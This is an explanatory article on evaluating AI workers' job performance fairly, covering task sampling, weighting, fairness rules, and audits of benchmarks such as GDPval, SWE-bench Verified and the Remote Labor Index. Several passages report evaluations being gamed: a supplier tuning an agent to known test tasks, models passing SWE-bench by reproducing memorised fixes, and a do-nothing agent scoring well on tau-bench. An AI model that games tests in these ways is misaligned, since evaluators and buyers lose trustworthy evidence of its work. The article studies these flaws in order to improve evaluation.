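# Evaluating the job performance of AI workers fairly and transparently

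## What is being evaluated, and what fair and transparent mean

An AI worker is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that does recurring work for which an employer would otherwise pay a person. Companies now use AI workers for tasks such as answering customers and fixing software. Whoever buys or runs one needs to know how well it does that work. The evaluation can affect whether a supplier wins a contract, whether someone loses a job, and whether customers have to deal with the system's mistakes. Evaluating AI workers draws on both computer system testing and employee appraisal.

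The running example is an invented online retailer that uses an AI worker, the refund agent, to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. Simple refunds, where the goods came back on time and undamaged, make up 70% of requests. Another 20% are partial or late refunds, which require some reading of the retailer's policy. The last 10% are disputes, in which the customer and the retailer disagree about what happened.

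### The whole system

The refund agent consists of a model, a harness, tools and permissions. The model is the trained network that reads a request and chooses the next step. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The tools are the order database and the payment system. The permissions set what the agent may do with those tools, such as the largest refund it may pay without a person's approval.

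A change to any of these can change the quality of the work, so a score for the model alone is a poor guide to the agent's performance. If the harness fails to fetch the delivery date, even an excellent model will misjudge late returns. If the retailer sets a very low payment limit, the agent will pass many requests to staff, so it will make few costly errors but save little labour.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of such systems, put the point in a compact notation. A model *M* and a harness *H* together take a task *T* and a starting workspace *E*₀ (the files, records and applications in which the work happens) and produce a record of actions *τ*, a changed workspace *E* and an outcome *O*. The assessment is then

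*S* = *V*(*T*, *E*₀, *τ*, *E*, *O*).

Neither *M* nor *H* appears inside *V*, so the assessor sees only what the two produced together. To credit or blame one of them, the assessor has to swap it, hold the other fixed and run the task again. The formula also shows why the agent's last message is weak evidence, since the message is only one part of the outcome. If it promises a refund, the other parts are the payment and the corrected order record.

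Xu and colleagues define the agent as the model and the harness, and treat permissions as part of the task. For judging job performance, it is more practical to count permissions as part of the agent, because the retailer buys and configures all three together. If the agent could pay any sum in a demonstration, the retailer learns little about how it will perform when it is allowed to pay only very small sums.

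### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a single piece of work with a result that someone can check, such as deciding one refund request. A job is the set of tasks and responsibilities that an employer gives to one worker. An occupation is a class of similar jobs across many employers, such as customer service representative.

Most data on work describe tasks and occupations. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used O\*NET, a US government database, to build a tree of job families, occupations and tasks. One branch, for example, runs from business and financial operations to accountants to preparing adjusting journal entries. They found 5,806 task descriptions involving computer use, across 743 occupations. The tree has no level for jobs, because the set of tasks in a job differs from one employer to the next.

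Many overclaims begin when an agent's success at some of a job's tasks is treated as proof that it can do the whole job. Someone who works on a retailer's refund desk, for example, may also notice that one batch of shoes keeps splitting at the seam and tell the warehouse. An agent that decides refund requests well has shown that it can do those tasks. Whether it can take over the job depends on what other work the job included and who will now do that work.

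### The decision behind the evaluation

Gottfredson (1991) observed that every measure of human job performance has drawbacks and that the organisation's goals largely determine which one is appropriate. Her guiding question, "criteria for what?", applies equally to software. The retailer has to make at least five decisions, which require different evidence.

| Decision | Evidence that bears on it |
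|---|---|
| Whether to deploy the agent | Its results on the retailer's own kinds of request, beside the results and cost of the present staff |
| Which work to give it | Separate results for simple refunds, partial or late refunds, and disputes |
| Which supplier to choose | Results of the rival agents on the same tasks under comparable conditions |
| How much supervision to require | The kinds of error, what each costs, and how often a person checking the work would notice it |
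| Whether to keep or replace it | Its record on the job over time, and current results for the alternatives |

A single average can mislead on several of these at once. Suppose two agents are each right 70% of the time. One decides every simple refund correctly and everything else wrongly, while the other makes errors at the same rate on all three kinds of request. The first could safely handle 7,000 requests a month in place of staff, if something reliably sorts the simple requests from the rest. A person would need to check all of the second agent's work.

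### Criteria, graders and validity

A criterion is a stated standard for judging a piece of work, such as "the agent refunds the amount the policy allows". A grader assigns the mark, and may be a program, an expert or another model. How far independent graders agree is also worth measuring. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Xu and colleagues give two examples with different graders. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, runs tests on the repaired code, while PresentBench uses a model to mark presentations against a checklist.

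Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. It depends on the conclusion and on how the score is used, so it makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without saying for what. A high score on simple refunds may be good evidence that the agent can handle simple refunds but almost no evidence that it can handle disputes.

*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching note from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists four ways a criterion can undermine validity, which go back to work by Brogden and Taylor in 1950. A criterion is deficient when it omits part of good performance. If the retailer counts only whether the agent paid the right sum, it leaves out whether the agent explained a refusal in terms the customer could understand. A criterion is contaminated when it reflects something other than performance. A refund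 agent's customer satisfaction score partly reflects whether customers got money, so an agent that approved every claim, including the fraudulent ones, might well score highest.

Contamination can also enter through the grader. In SIOP's example, a supervisor learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more highly than they deserve. A grader who knows which answers came from an expensive new system is in much the same position. (Contamination of test data is a different fault: the tasks or their answers have got into the model's training data, or the system can reach them during the test. The criterion may be perfectly sound when that happens.)

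The remaining two faults, scale unit bias and distortion, concern arithmetic. Scale unit bias means that equal steps on the scale do not represent equal differences in the work. For example, the step from "poor" to "fair" may represent a much larger difference than the step from "fair" to "good". Distortion means combining the elements of a criterion with the wrong weights, for example by letting a courteous tone offset a wrong payment. SIOP recommends using several criteria, and notes the usual trade-off between measures that are easy to take and measures that are meaningful.

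That trade-off is a current problem for AI. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) warns employers not to choose criterion measures for convenience. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks onto the US labour market. They concluded that convenience is a major driver of the field, with benchmarks favouring work that has easily written instructions and easily verified results.

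### Fair to whom

Fairness in an evaluation concerns the people its result affects. A supplier has a complaint if the retailer tests its agent through a faulty connection to the order database and a rival's agent through a working one. The refund staff have a complaint if they handle the disputes in the comparison while the agent handles the simple refunds, since their jobs may depend on the outcome. Customers usually take no part in the test, but the errors affect them. The overall accuracy figure will not show whether those errors fall mainly on people who write in halting English. Whether an evaluator owes anything to the AI system itself is a separate, unsettled question.

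These groups want different things from the same test. Suppliers would like conditions in which their systems perform best, staff have reason to insist on the conditions in which the agent would replace them, and customers have most at stake in the cases that go wrong. No single procedure is likely to satisfy all of them fully, which is one reason to choose the procedure before anyone knows who will gain from it.

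In *Organizational Justice*, a review of research on fairness at work, Colquitt distinguishes four kinds of justice: fair outcomes (distributive), a fair process for reaching them (procedural), respectful treatment (interpersonal) and honest explanation (informational). The customers' complaint about where errors fall is distributive, while the suppliers and staff are complaining about procedure, for which psychologists have a well-known set of rules.

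### Leventhal's rules

Leventhal (1980), in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?*, proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure for allocating rewards is fair: consistency, bias suppression, accuracy, correctability, representativeness and ethicality. According to Bobocel and Gosse's history of the subject, *Procedural Justice*, the rules began largely as speculation and gained support later. In a 1986 study, Jerald Greenberg asked managers what had made an appraisal they received especially fair or unfair. Their answers included consistent standards and the ability to appeal, which are both close to rules on Leventhal's list, and two-way communication, which he had not named as a rule. Experiments that varied a single rule, such as accuracy, also changed how fair people thought a procedure was. Leventhal expected the weight of each rule to vary with the context.

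All this evidence is about what people perceive as fair, and there is no reason to study the job satisfaction of an AI agent that handles refunds. But Leventhal also assumed that people care about fair procedures because such procedures make fair outcomes more likely. That reason also applies to AI workers, so we can use it to decide which procedures for evaluating people fairly should carry over to them.

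Consistency means using the same procedure across people and over time. It also applies across rival agents and the staff the retailer compares them with. Bias suppression means that neither self-interest nor preconception should influence the decision. This rule applies to the evaluators, because a supplier that grades its own agent has an interest in the result, and so does the manager who argued for buying it. Accuracy requires good information and informed opinion, and it applies fully to agents. If anything, the standard can be higher for a machine, because the retailer can give the agent the same request a hundred times and keep a full record of what it did, which no employee would put up with.

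Correctability is the chance to reverse a wrong decision. An employee can appeal against a bad rating, but when a refund agent is rated, the people with reason to appeal are the supplier, the staff and the customers. Representativeness requires a procedure to reflect the concerns of everyone affected, and most researchers count "voice", the chance to give input, as part of it. The agent's configuration contains no grievance for the retailer to hear, but the refund staff can give useful input because they know which requests are hard and which shortcuts cause trouble later. Consulting them improves the test as well as their opinion of it.

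Ethicality is the hardest rule to apply to an AI agent. Leventhal defined it as compatibility with the moral values that the individual accepts, which has no clear meaning when the agent is the one being appraised. The rule still constrains how the retailer treats people during the evaluation. Secretly timing staff to get a comparison figure would break it, and so would trying an untested agent on real disputes without telling the customers.

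### Appraisal as due process

Folger, Konovsky and Cropanzano (1992) based their model of fair appraisal on the courts. *Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions*, by Pichler, Beenen and Wood, summarises the model's requirements as adequate notice, a fair hearing and judgment based on evidence. Folger and his co-authors were arguing against the "test metaphor", the habit of treating an appraisal as a measuring instrument. This means assuming that work performance can be measured validly and reliably, that raters can judge it accurately, and that some ultimate criterion of performance exists. They questioned these assumptions, pointing to raters' systematic errors and political motives.

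The test metaphor suits software better than staff, because repeated trials under controlled conditions make performance easier to measure. It is still imperfect for software, because human graders still have motives and the retailer has no ultimate criterion for refunds either. The retailer must somehow weigh money paid out in error against customers wrongly refused.

Adequate notice means publishing and explaining the standards beforehand and giving feedback along the way. For an AI worker, the supplier needs notice of the criteria, because it cannot configure an agent to follow a late-returns policy it has never seen. The criteria also need to be in the agent's instructions. If nobody gave the agent the rule on late returns, marking it down for breaking that rule measures the retailer's instructions. Notice should not extend to the exact test tasks, because a supplier that has them can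 game the evaluation by tuning its agent to those tasks, which raises the score without improving the work.

A fair hearing lets the employee present evidence. For an AI worker, the supplier can do this, for instance by showing that the answer key is based on a misreading of the policy. Staff can also present evidence if the comparison misstates their work. Judgment based on evidence applies to AI workers unchanged. It is the least studied part of the model, and Pichler and colleagues found too few primary studies of it to combine in a meta-analysis.

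The best test of the whole model with people is a field experiment by Taylor and colleagues (1995), *Due-Process in Performance-Appraisal*, which randomly assigned pairs of employees and managers either to a due-process system or to the existing one. Employees under due process received lower ratings but thought the system fairer and the appraisals more accurate, and they were more inclined to stay with the organisation. A refund agent has no counterpart to these reactions. The managers' results are more directly relevant, because people still run the evaluation of an AI worker. Managers under due process reported less distortion of appraisals for their own ends, although self-reports like these are suggestive at best.

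### Four kinds of transparency

An evaluator can be transparent about the criteria, the tasks, the conditions and the results separately. Transparency about criteria means publishing the standards and their weights, which there is seldom a good reason to withhold. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders check that the test resembles the work, but publishing all of them also lets them leak into training data. An evaluator can instead publish a sample and describe the overall mix. Transparency about conditions means disclosing the model version, the harness, the tools and permissions, the number of attempts, and the time and help that the people in the comparison had. Transparency about results means reporting failures and separate figures for each kind of work, as well as the average.

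Openness lets the people affected by a test find its faults and object to them, but it does not make the test fair. The retailer could publish a deficient criterion in full and apply it to everyone.

Suppose a supplier announces that its agent handles 90% of the retailer's refund requests correctly. A reader would need the criteria to see whether "correctly" includes explaining a refusal, the conditions to see whether a member of staff had approved each payment, and the tasks to see whether the test contained disputes in their usual proportion. The reader would also need the results for each type of request, because an agent that got every dispute wrong and everything else right would score 90% while failing 1,000 customers a month.

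## Choosing tasks that represent the job

An evaluator can test an AI worker on only a small part of the work it will do, so the choice of tasks limits what anyone can conclude from the score. To choose representative tasks, the evaluator can list the job's duties, weight them by how often they come up and how serious an error would be, draw a sample of real cases, and state what the sample leaves out.

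### Listing and weighting the duties

The retailer can start the list with its log of refund requests, but the log omits work that leaves no record, such as phone calls staff may make to customers whose messages make no sense. The retailer should ask refund staff what else they do. Those duties belong on the list even if the agent will never perform them, because someone will still have to do them.

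The weights matter because an agent's success rate usually differs between duties. Suppose the refund agent correctly handles 95% of simple refunds, 80% of partial or late refunds and 50% of disputes, and that an error costs the retailer $10, $40 and $200 respectively. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Request type | Requests a month | Success rate | Errors | Cost per error | Monthly loss | Share of loss |
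|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7,000 | 95% | 350 | $10 | $3,500 | 3% |
| Partial or late | 2,000 | 80% | 400 | $40 | $16,000 | 13% |
| Dispute | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | $200 | $100,000 | 84% |
| All | 10,000 | 87.5% | 1,250 | | $119,500 | 100% |

Let *p*ₖ be the success rate on request type *k*, *w*ₖ that type's share of all requests, *c*ₖ the cost of an error and *N* the number of requests a month. Then

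overall success = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

monthly loss = *N* Σ *w*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)*c*ₖ.

The first formula gives 87.5%. Counting the three types equally gives 75% from the same results. If the retailer wants to know what share of requests the agent will decide correctly, the right figure is 87.5%. The 75% figure would apply to a business where a third of all requests are disputes, unlike this one. An evaluator can arrive at it accidentally by testing the same number of cases of each type and taking a plain average.

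Disputes cause about 84% of the loss, which neither percentage shows. Raising success on simple refunds from 95% to 100% would add 3.5 points to the overall score but save $3,500 a month. Raising success on disputes from 50% to 60% would add one point and save $20,000. A supplier who wanted a better overall score would work on the simple refunds. The retailer might do best to leave disputes to its staff. This would remove $100,000 of expected loss, before counting staff wages and errors, and the agent would still handle 90% of the requests.

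The cost of an error is harder to estimate than the frequency of a request, because it includes lost sales to customers who never come back. But the retailer can check whether its conclusion holds under a different estimate. If a wrong decision on a dispute cost $50 instead of $200, disputes would still cause 56% of the loss.

### Sampling real cases

The retailer should draw its test cases at random from past requests, over a period long enough to include the busy season. Someone who picks cases by hand is likely to choose straightforward ones. But a random sample of 200 requests would contain only about 20 disputes, and a different result on one of them would change the estimated monthly loss by $10,000. The retailer can instead draw 60 simple refunds, 60 partial or late refunds and 80 disputes, at random within each type, and weight the results by each type's real share of requests (70%,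 20% and 10%) when it calculates the overall figure. A different result on one dispute would then change the estimate by $2,500.

Records of past cases may also contain hindsight. The file on an old dispute may include a note, added a week later, that the courier had found the parcel. The retailer should remove anything the agent could not have known at the time. Public tests have the same problem. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) found that about 5% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, are written from a point in time that has now passed. One of these tasks calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A system with web access can now look up what happened.

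A statement of what the sample leaves out is more useful if it includes how much the missing cases could change the score. The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 freelance projects. US export controls interrupted its designers' first evaluation of Anthropic's model Fable 5 after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model had succeeded on 16.1% of those. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest of any system. The retailer can do the same calculation for requests it has to exclude, for instance because the records are incomplete.

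### How five tests chose their tasks

Researchers who build public tests face the same choices on a larger scale, and they made them differently in five recent tests of paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) uses economic statistics to select occupations, and professionals wrote its tasks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks from bankers, consultants and lawyers who acted out client projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is built from experts' finished work in 55 fields. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a survey of the duties that workers would like to hand over.

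| Test | Tasks | Source | Selection rule | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 in 44 occupations | Professionals, writing from their own past work | Mostly digital occupations with the highest total pay, in the nine largest sectors of the US economy | 7 hours on average |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Freelancers' completed projects | Complete and reproducible projects without client contact or physical work | Mean 28.9 hours, median 11.5 |
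| APEX-Agents | 480 in banking, consulting and law | Professionals, writing about role-played projects | Work that matters in a survey of the three professions and that is hard for current agents | 1.8 hours on average, by experts' estimates |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 in 55 fields | Experts' finished projects | Every field, with realistic, lengthy and checkable work | Days or weeks |
| JobBench | 130 in 35 occupations | Annotators, with AI assistance | Duties that workers want to delegate, in occupations with large total pay | About 16 minutes of running time for GPT-5.4 on the harder half |

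Of the selection rules, GDPval's is tied most explicitly to the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues took the sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. Within each sector they chose the five occupations with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital, with tasks weighted by their relevance, importance and frequency ratings in the O\*NET database. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote the benchmark's tasks, and each task went through about five human reviews. The number of tasks does not depend on the size of the occupation. The public subset contains five for each, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with many.

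The Remote Labor Index has the best claim to realism, because every project in it is work that somebody paid for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the designers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 of them. The selection rules require a result that judges can see or hear, so the projects lean towards design, video and audio. They also exclude projects that require direct contact with a client, such as customer service, so a retailer choosing an AI agent to handle refunds can learn little from the index.

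Li and colleagues chose tasks for JobBench using a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. Reporters most wanted to hand over fact-checking, so one JobBench task for them involves comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance. By contrast, a GDPval task for reporters is to edit an article from sources that someone has already assembled. Choosing tasks by workers' preferences is a sensible way to decide which duties to delegate first, but it does not produce a sample of the whole job, because it leaves out the duties reporters would rather keep.

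Sun and colleagues admitted a task to Agents' Last Exam only if its result could be clearly checked. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", because the task doesn't define a correct game, but accept a task to reproduce a particular existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. The rule makes grading cheaper and easier to repeat, but it also excludes work where part of the skill is deciding what to make.

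Two of the tests used agents to help select the tasks, with opposite effects. The professionals who wrote tasks for APEX-Agents could try a draft on leading agents and revise it after seeing the answers, which tends to remove work that agents already do well. Brand and Burnham thought it was unclear how far this had made the tasks unrepresentative. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents had, between them, earned more than 90% of its scoring items, which removes work that no current agent can do. Either way, the score partly depends on which agents existed when the researchers built the test. If the retailer kept only the disputes that its current agent gets wrong, it could use them to improve the agent, but testing on them would greatly understate the agent's success rate.

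All five headline scores give every task the same weight, so none reflects how serious an error is. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing answers were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but the experts judged about 3% catastrophic, a category that included insulting a customer or giving the wrong diagnosis. The win rate counts both kinds of answer equally as losses.

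### Why the scores ranged from 4% to 74%

According to Brand and Burnham's comparison, the best systems in February 2026 scored about 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, the AI's work beat a professional's 60% of the time and tied 14% of the time. The Remote Labor Index score is likewise the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. On APEX-Agents, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for the task, and it isn't compared with human work, so the 30% is not quite on the same scale.

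Task length does not explain the order of the scores on the three benchmarks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet systems did much better on GDPval. Within GDPval, win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily after that. Longer projects were apparently no harder for the models on the Remote Labor Index. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index's designers found that newer models' success stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. The models still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they can finish in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

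The type of output explains more of the difference in scores. GDPval mostly requires office documents, and 88% of APEX-Agents tasks require only a written message. The Remote Labor Index requires 3D models, animations, floor plans and song arrangements. When Scale Labs analysed failed projects from the first round, the most common fault was poor quality, at 46%, while 36% were incomplete, for example because files were missing or a video stopped early. Brand and Burnham also attributed the low scores partly to AI models' general weakness with images, sound and video.

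The amount of context helps explain the gap between GDPval and APEX-Agents. A GDPval task comes with the files it needs and little else. In APEX-Agents, the agent works in a simulated project with 166 files on average, many of them irrelevant, and must find the ones it needs. The Remote Labor Index also supplies only the necessary material, so irrelevant files cannot explain its low scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of cutting GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Human experts graded GPT-5's answers to them as worse, particularly because the model struggled to work out the context. The experiment covered only one model on an early version of the tasks, so it is weak evidence of how much current systems would lose.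 But it does show that whoever wrote the full prompts had already done some of the professional's work. The retailer could easily do the same when writing its test cases. A test case stating that the customer returned the goods on day 34 and that the policy allows 30 days is much easier than the customer's actual message, which might be that she sent the shoes back ages ago and is still waiting.

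The setup may have lowered two of the scores as well. In the first evaluations on the Remote Labor Index, agents had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. The designers gave agents more time and better-equipped computers before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored about 4%, so these limits were probably not the main obstacle. Brand and Burnham suspected that the large set of special tools in APEX-Agents also held agents back, and that agents would do better if they could write code instead.

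The three tests differ in all these respects at once, so the scores cannot show how much each difference contributed. Output type looks like the main reason for the very low scores on the Remote Labor Index. For APEX-Agents, the cluttered files, the strict pass rule and the revision of tasks against agents could each explain some or all of the gap.

### Later scores

Scores have risen since February. On GDPval, Li and colleagues cite 83.0% for GPT-5.4, again counting wins and ties. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models account for only part of the rise from 4%. The designers also gave the agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. Fable 5, which costs more to run, had a budget of $150 per project,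 compared with $50 for the others.

Sun and colleagues reported a best pass rate of 24.0% on Agents' Last Exam, achieved by GPT-5.5. On the newer leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Sun and colleagues used 152 public tasks and the newer version has 122, so the change of tasks may explain some of the increase.

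On the harder half of JobBench's tasks, the best score that Li and colleagues found was 45.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, which covers the same occupations but has fewer conflicts between sources and doesn't require searching the web. Two tests can therefore cover the same occupations and still give very different impressions of what an AI worker can do.

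### Which work the tests leave out

These five tests were designed with more care over representation than most. In the mapping of 43 agent benchmarks described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that the tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the test examples involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment. They largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

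GDPval had the widest coverage of the benchmarks in the mapping, with about 48% of the work domains and 59% of the skills. A domain counts as covered if it contains even one task, so broad coverage does not mean that the proportions are right. Coverage also depends on the classification. Sun and colleagues counted GDPval as covering 16 of their 55 fields and the Remote Labor Index as covering 14. Their own test covered all 55, as expected, because they had drawn up the list of fields for it. Wang and colleagues had a language model assign the tasks to categories, and it agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample of 90. Errors at that rate could change the exact figures, but they could hardly produce the large imbalance Wang and colleagues found.

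### From tasks to whole jobs

Brand and Burnham argue that even very high scores would not show that AI can take over whole jobs. In each of the three tests they reviewed, a system receives one fixed instruction, works alone and hands in one set of results. Human workers go back and forth with a client or manager to find out what is wanted, and they have to keep the company's policies and other projects in mind. Brand and Burnham still expect progress on the tests to go with real usefulness. They think people in these occupations would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as has already happened in programming.

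The survey behind APEX-Agents gives a rough idea of how much of the job such tests leave out. Vidgen and colleagues asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their working time. Core professional activities took up 47% of it, meetings 14%, and other communication about the same as meetings. Even the core activities include contact with customers, which takes up about a tenth of core time for both consultants and lawyers. An AI worker might make some of the meetings and administration unnecessary, but a test made of single instructions cannot show which.

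The designers have reasonable arguments for testing this way. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so adoption figures come late, while a test can show earlier what a system can do. Scale Labs argues that tests of isolated skills reveal little about how far automation has come, and that completed commercial projects allow a direct comparison with work of a professional standard. Sun and colleagues add that researchers tend to make progress on whatever they can measure, so fields such as manufacturing or law may be neglected if they lack good tests.

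Researchers disagree about what a high score would justify. Sun and colleagues say that an agent that passes their exam "demonstrates readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work in that profession". Li and colleagues warn strongly against using JobBench to decide whether an AI system can replace workers, and Patwardhan and colleagues did not intend GDPval's results to justify hiring or firing decisions.

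A high score on Agents' Last Exam is good evidence only that a system can do the kind of work in the test when someone else has defined it. The projects are long and realistic, but each one comes with its input files chosen and its result specified. An agent could complete every accounting project of this kind without ever having to notice that the client had asked for the wrong one.

That gives the retailer a reason to try an agent on the retailer's own requests, but it cannot replace the trial. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out customer service. Disputes, where the refund agent's errors cost the most, involve both.

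## Setting the criteria and grading the work

Once the retailer has its test cases, it must define good work for each one and choose who or what will grade it. The criteria should be specific enough for every grader to apply the same standard. For example, "refunds the amount the policy allows, to the card the customer paid with" is better than "handles the request well", which each grader could interpret differently. Evaluators have four main ways to apply such criteria.

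| Method | What it can judge | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Results with a definite right answer, such as the sum paid | Writing and verifying the checks, after which each run is cheap | Rejecting correct work in an unexpected form, or passing wrong work that the checks do not reach |
| Rubric | Several qualities of one piece of work, each marked separately | Experts' time to write it, then the marking | Leaving out something important, or insisting on something trivial |
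| Blind comparison by experts | Overall quality, including qualities nobody wrote down | Experts' time on every comparison | Disagreement between experts, and the influence of style |
| Model as judge | Much of what experts judge, less reliably | A small charge per verdict, plus expert grades to check it against | Systematic preferences, for instance for work by the same model |

An evaluation can combine automated checks with human judgment. A retailer that uses an AI agent to handle refunds could have a program check the agent's payments and ask experienced staff to judge the agent's explanations.

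### Programs that check the result

After the agent finishes, a program can compare the order database and payment record with what they should contain. It grades identical results the same way, but it checks only what its author thought to include.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grading program passes the agent on these tasks if the booking database is unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o. The retailer would make the same mistake if it graded refusals by checking only that no money had left its account. It can catch such faults by running a do-nothing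 agent through the test first. It should also check that the customer received a correct reason for the refusal.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions a sound test must meet. Task validity means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the grader passes the work if and only if the system has completed the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. These flaws inflated some scores and lowered others. KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points because its checks varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or memory layout. OSWorld, a test of using a computer, understated one agent's success on browser tasks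 by 28 points because websites had changed since its designers wrote the checks.

Their checklist of remedies is still in use. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which introduces a test of AI research agents, goes through each item and admits that the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified should have been a strong case for grading by program. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 software repairs, and OpenAI then selected 500 for the benchmark. The grading program runs tests that the software's developers wrote for the original repair.

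OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, which is not in the task description, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description covers a single bug, but the original developers had fixed three together and the tests check all three.

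OpenAI audited tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even so, the 82 faulty tasks it found are 16% of the benchmark's 500, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning referred to a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required this parameter, but the description did not mention it. A model that has seen the answer can pass a faulty test like this, while a more capable model that has not seen it can fail.

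OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. Some tests were again too strict, and others were so weak that incomplete repairs could pass. The best reported score had reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

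OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so other groups should repeat the audits. But the faults it describes are easy to understand. Developers wrote the tests to check one specific change to their own code, and benchmark designers later used them to judge every possible repair.

### Whether people would accept the work

Even a sound test may cover too little. A software project's maintainers, who decide which changes to merge, also care whether a fix is readable and fits the rest of the project.

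METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written repairs for SWE-bench Verified tasks without telling them who or what had written each one. About half of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers rejected some repairs for poor style, but others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

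To adjust the scores, METR mixed in 47 human repairs that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every system's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a system with 34% received an adjusted score of 50%. The retailer can do the same by mixing past decisions by its best staff in with the agent's. If graders also reject a third of the staff's decisions, a low mark for the agent is weaker evidence that it performed badly.

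METR does not claim that the systems were incapable of acceptable work. The systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a repair after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

Human acceptance is also a fallible criterion. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 717 proposed changes and found that the outcome often depended on how the project handled proposals as well as on the agent's work. The retailer should likewise be wary of counting a refund decision as correct just because a supervisor approved it.

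### Rubrics

A rubric lets an evaluator state these further requirements and mark each separately. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ambitious example from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending more than 40 hours on each. Programs mark some lines of the rubric, and a model marks others, such as readability. One program runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault.

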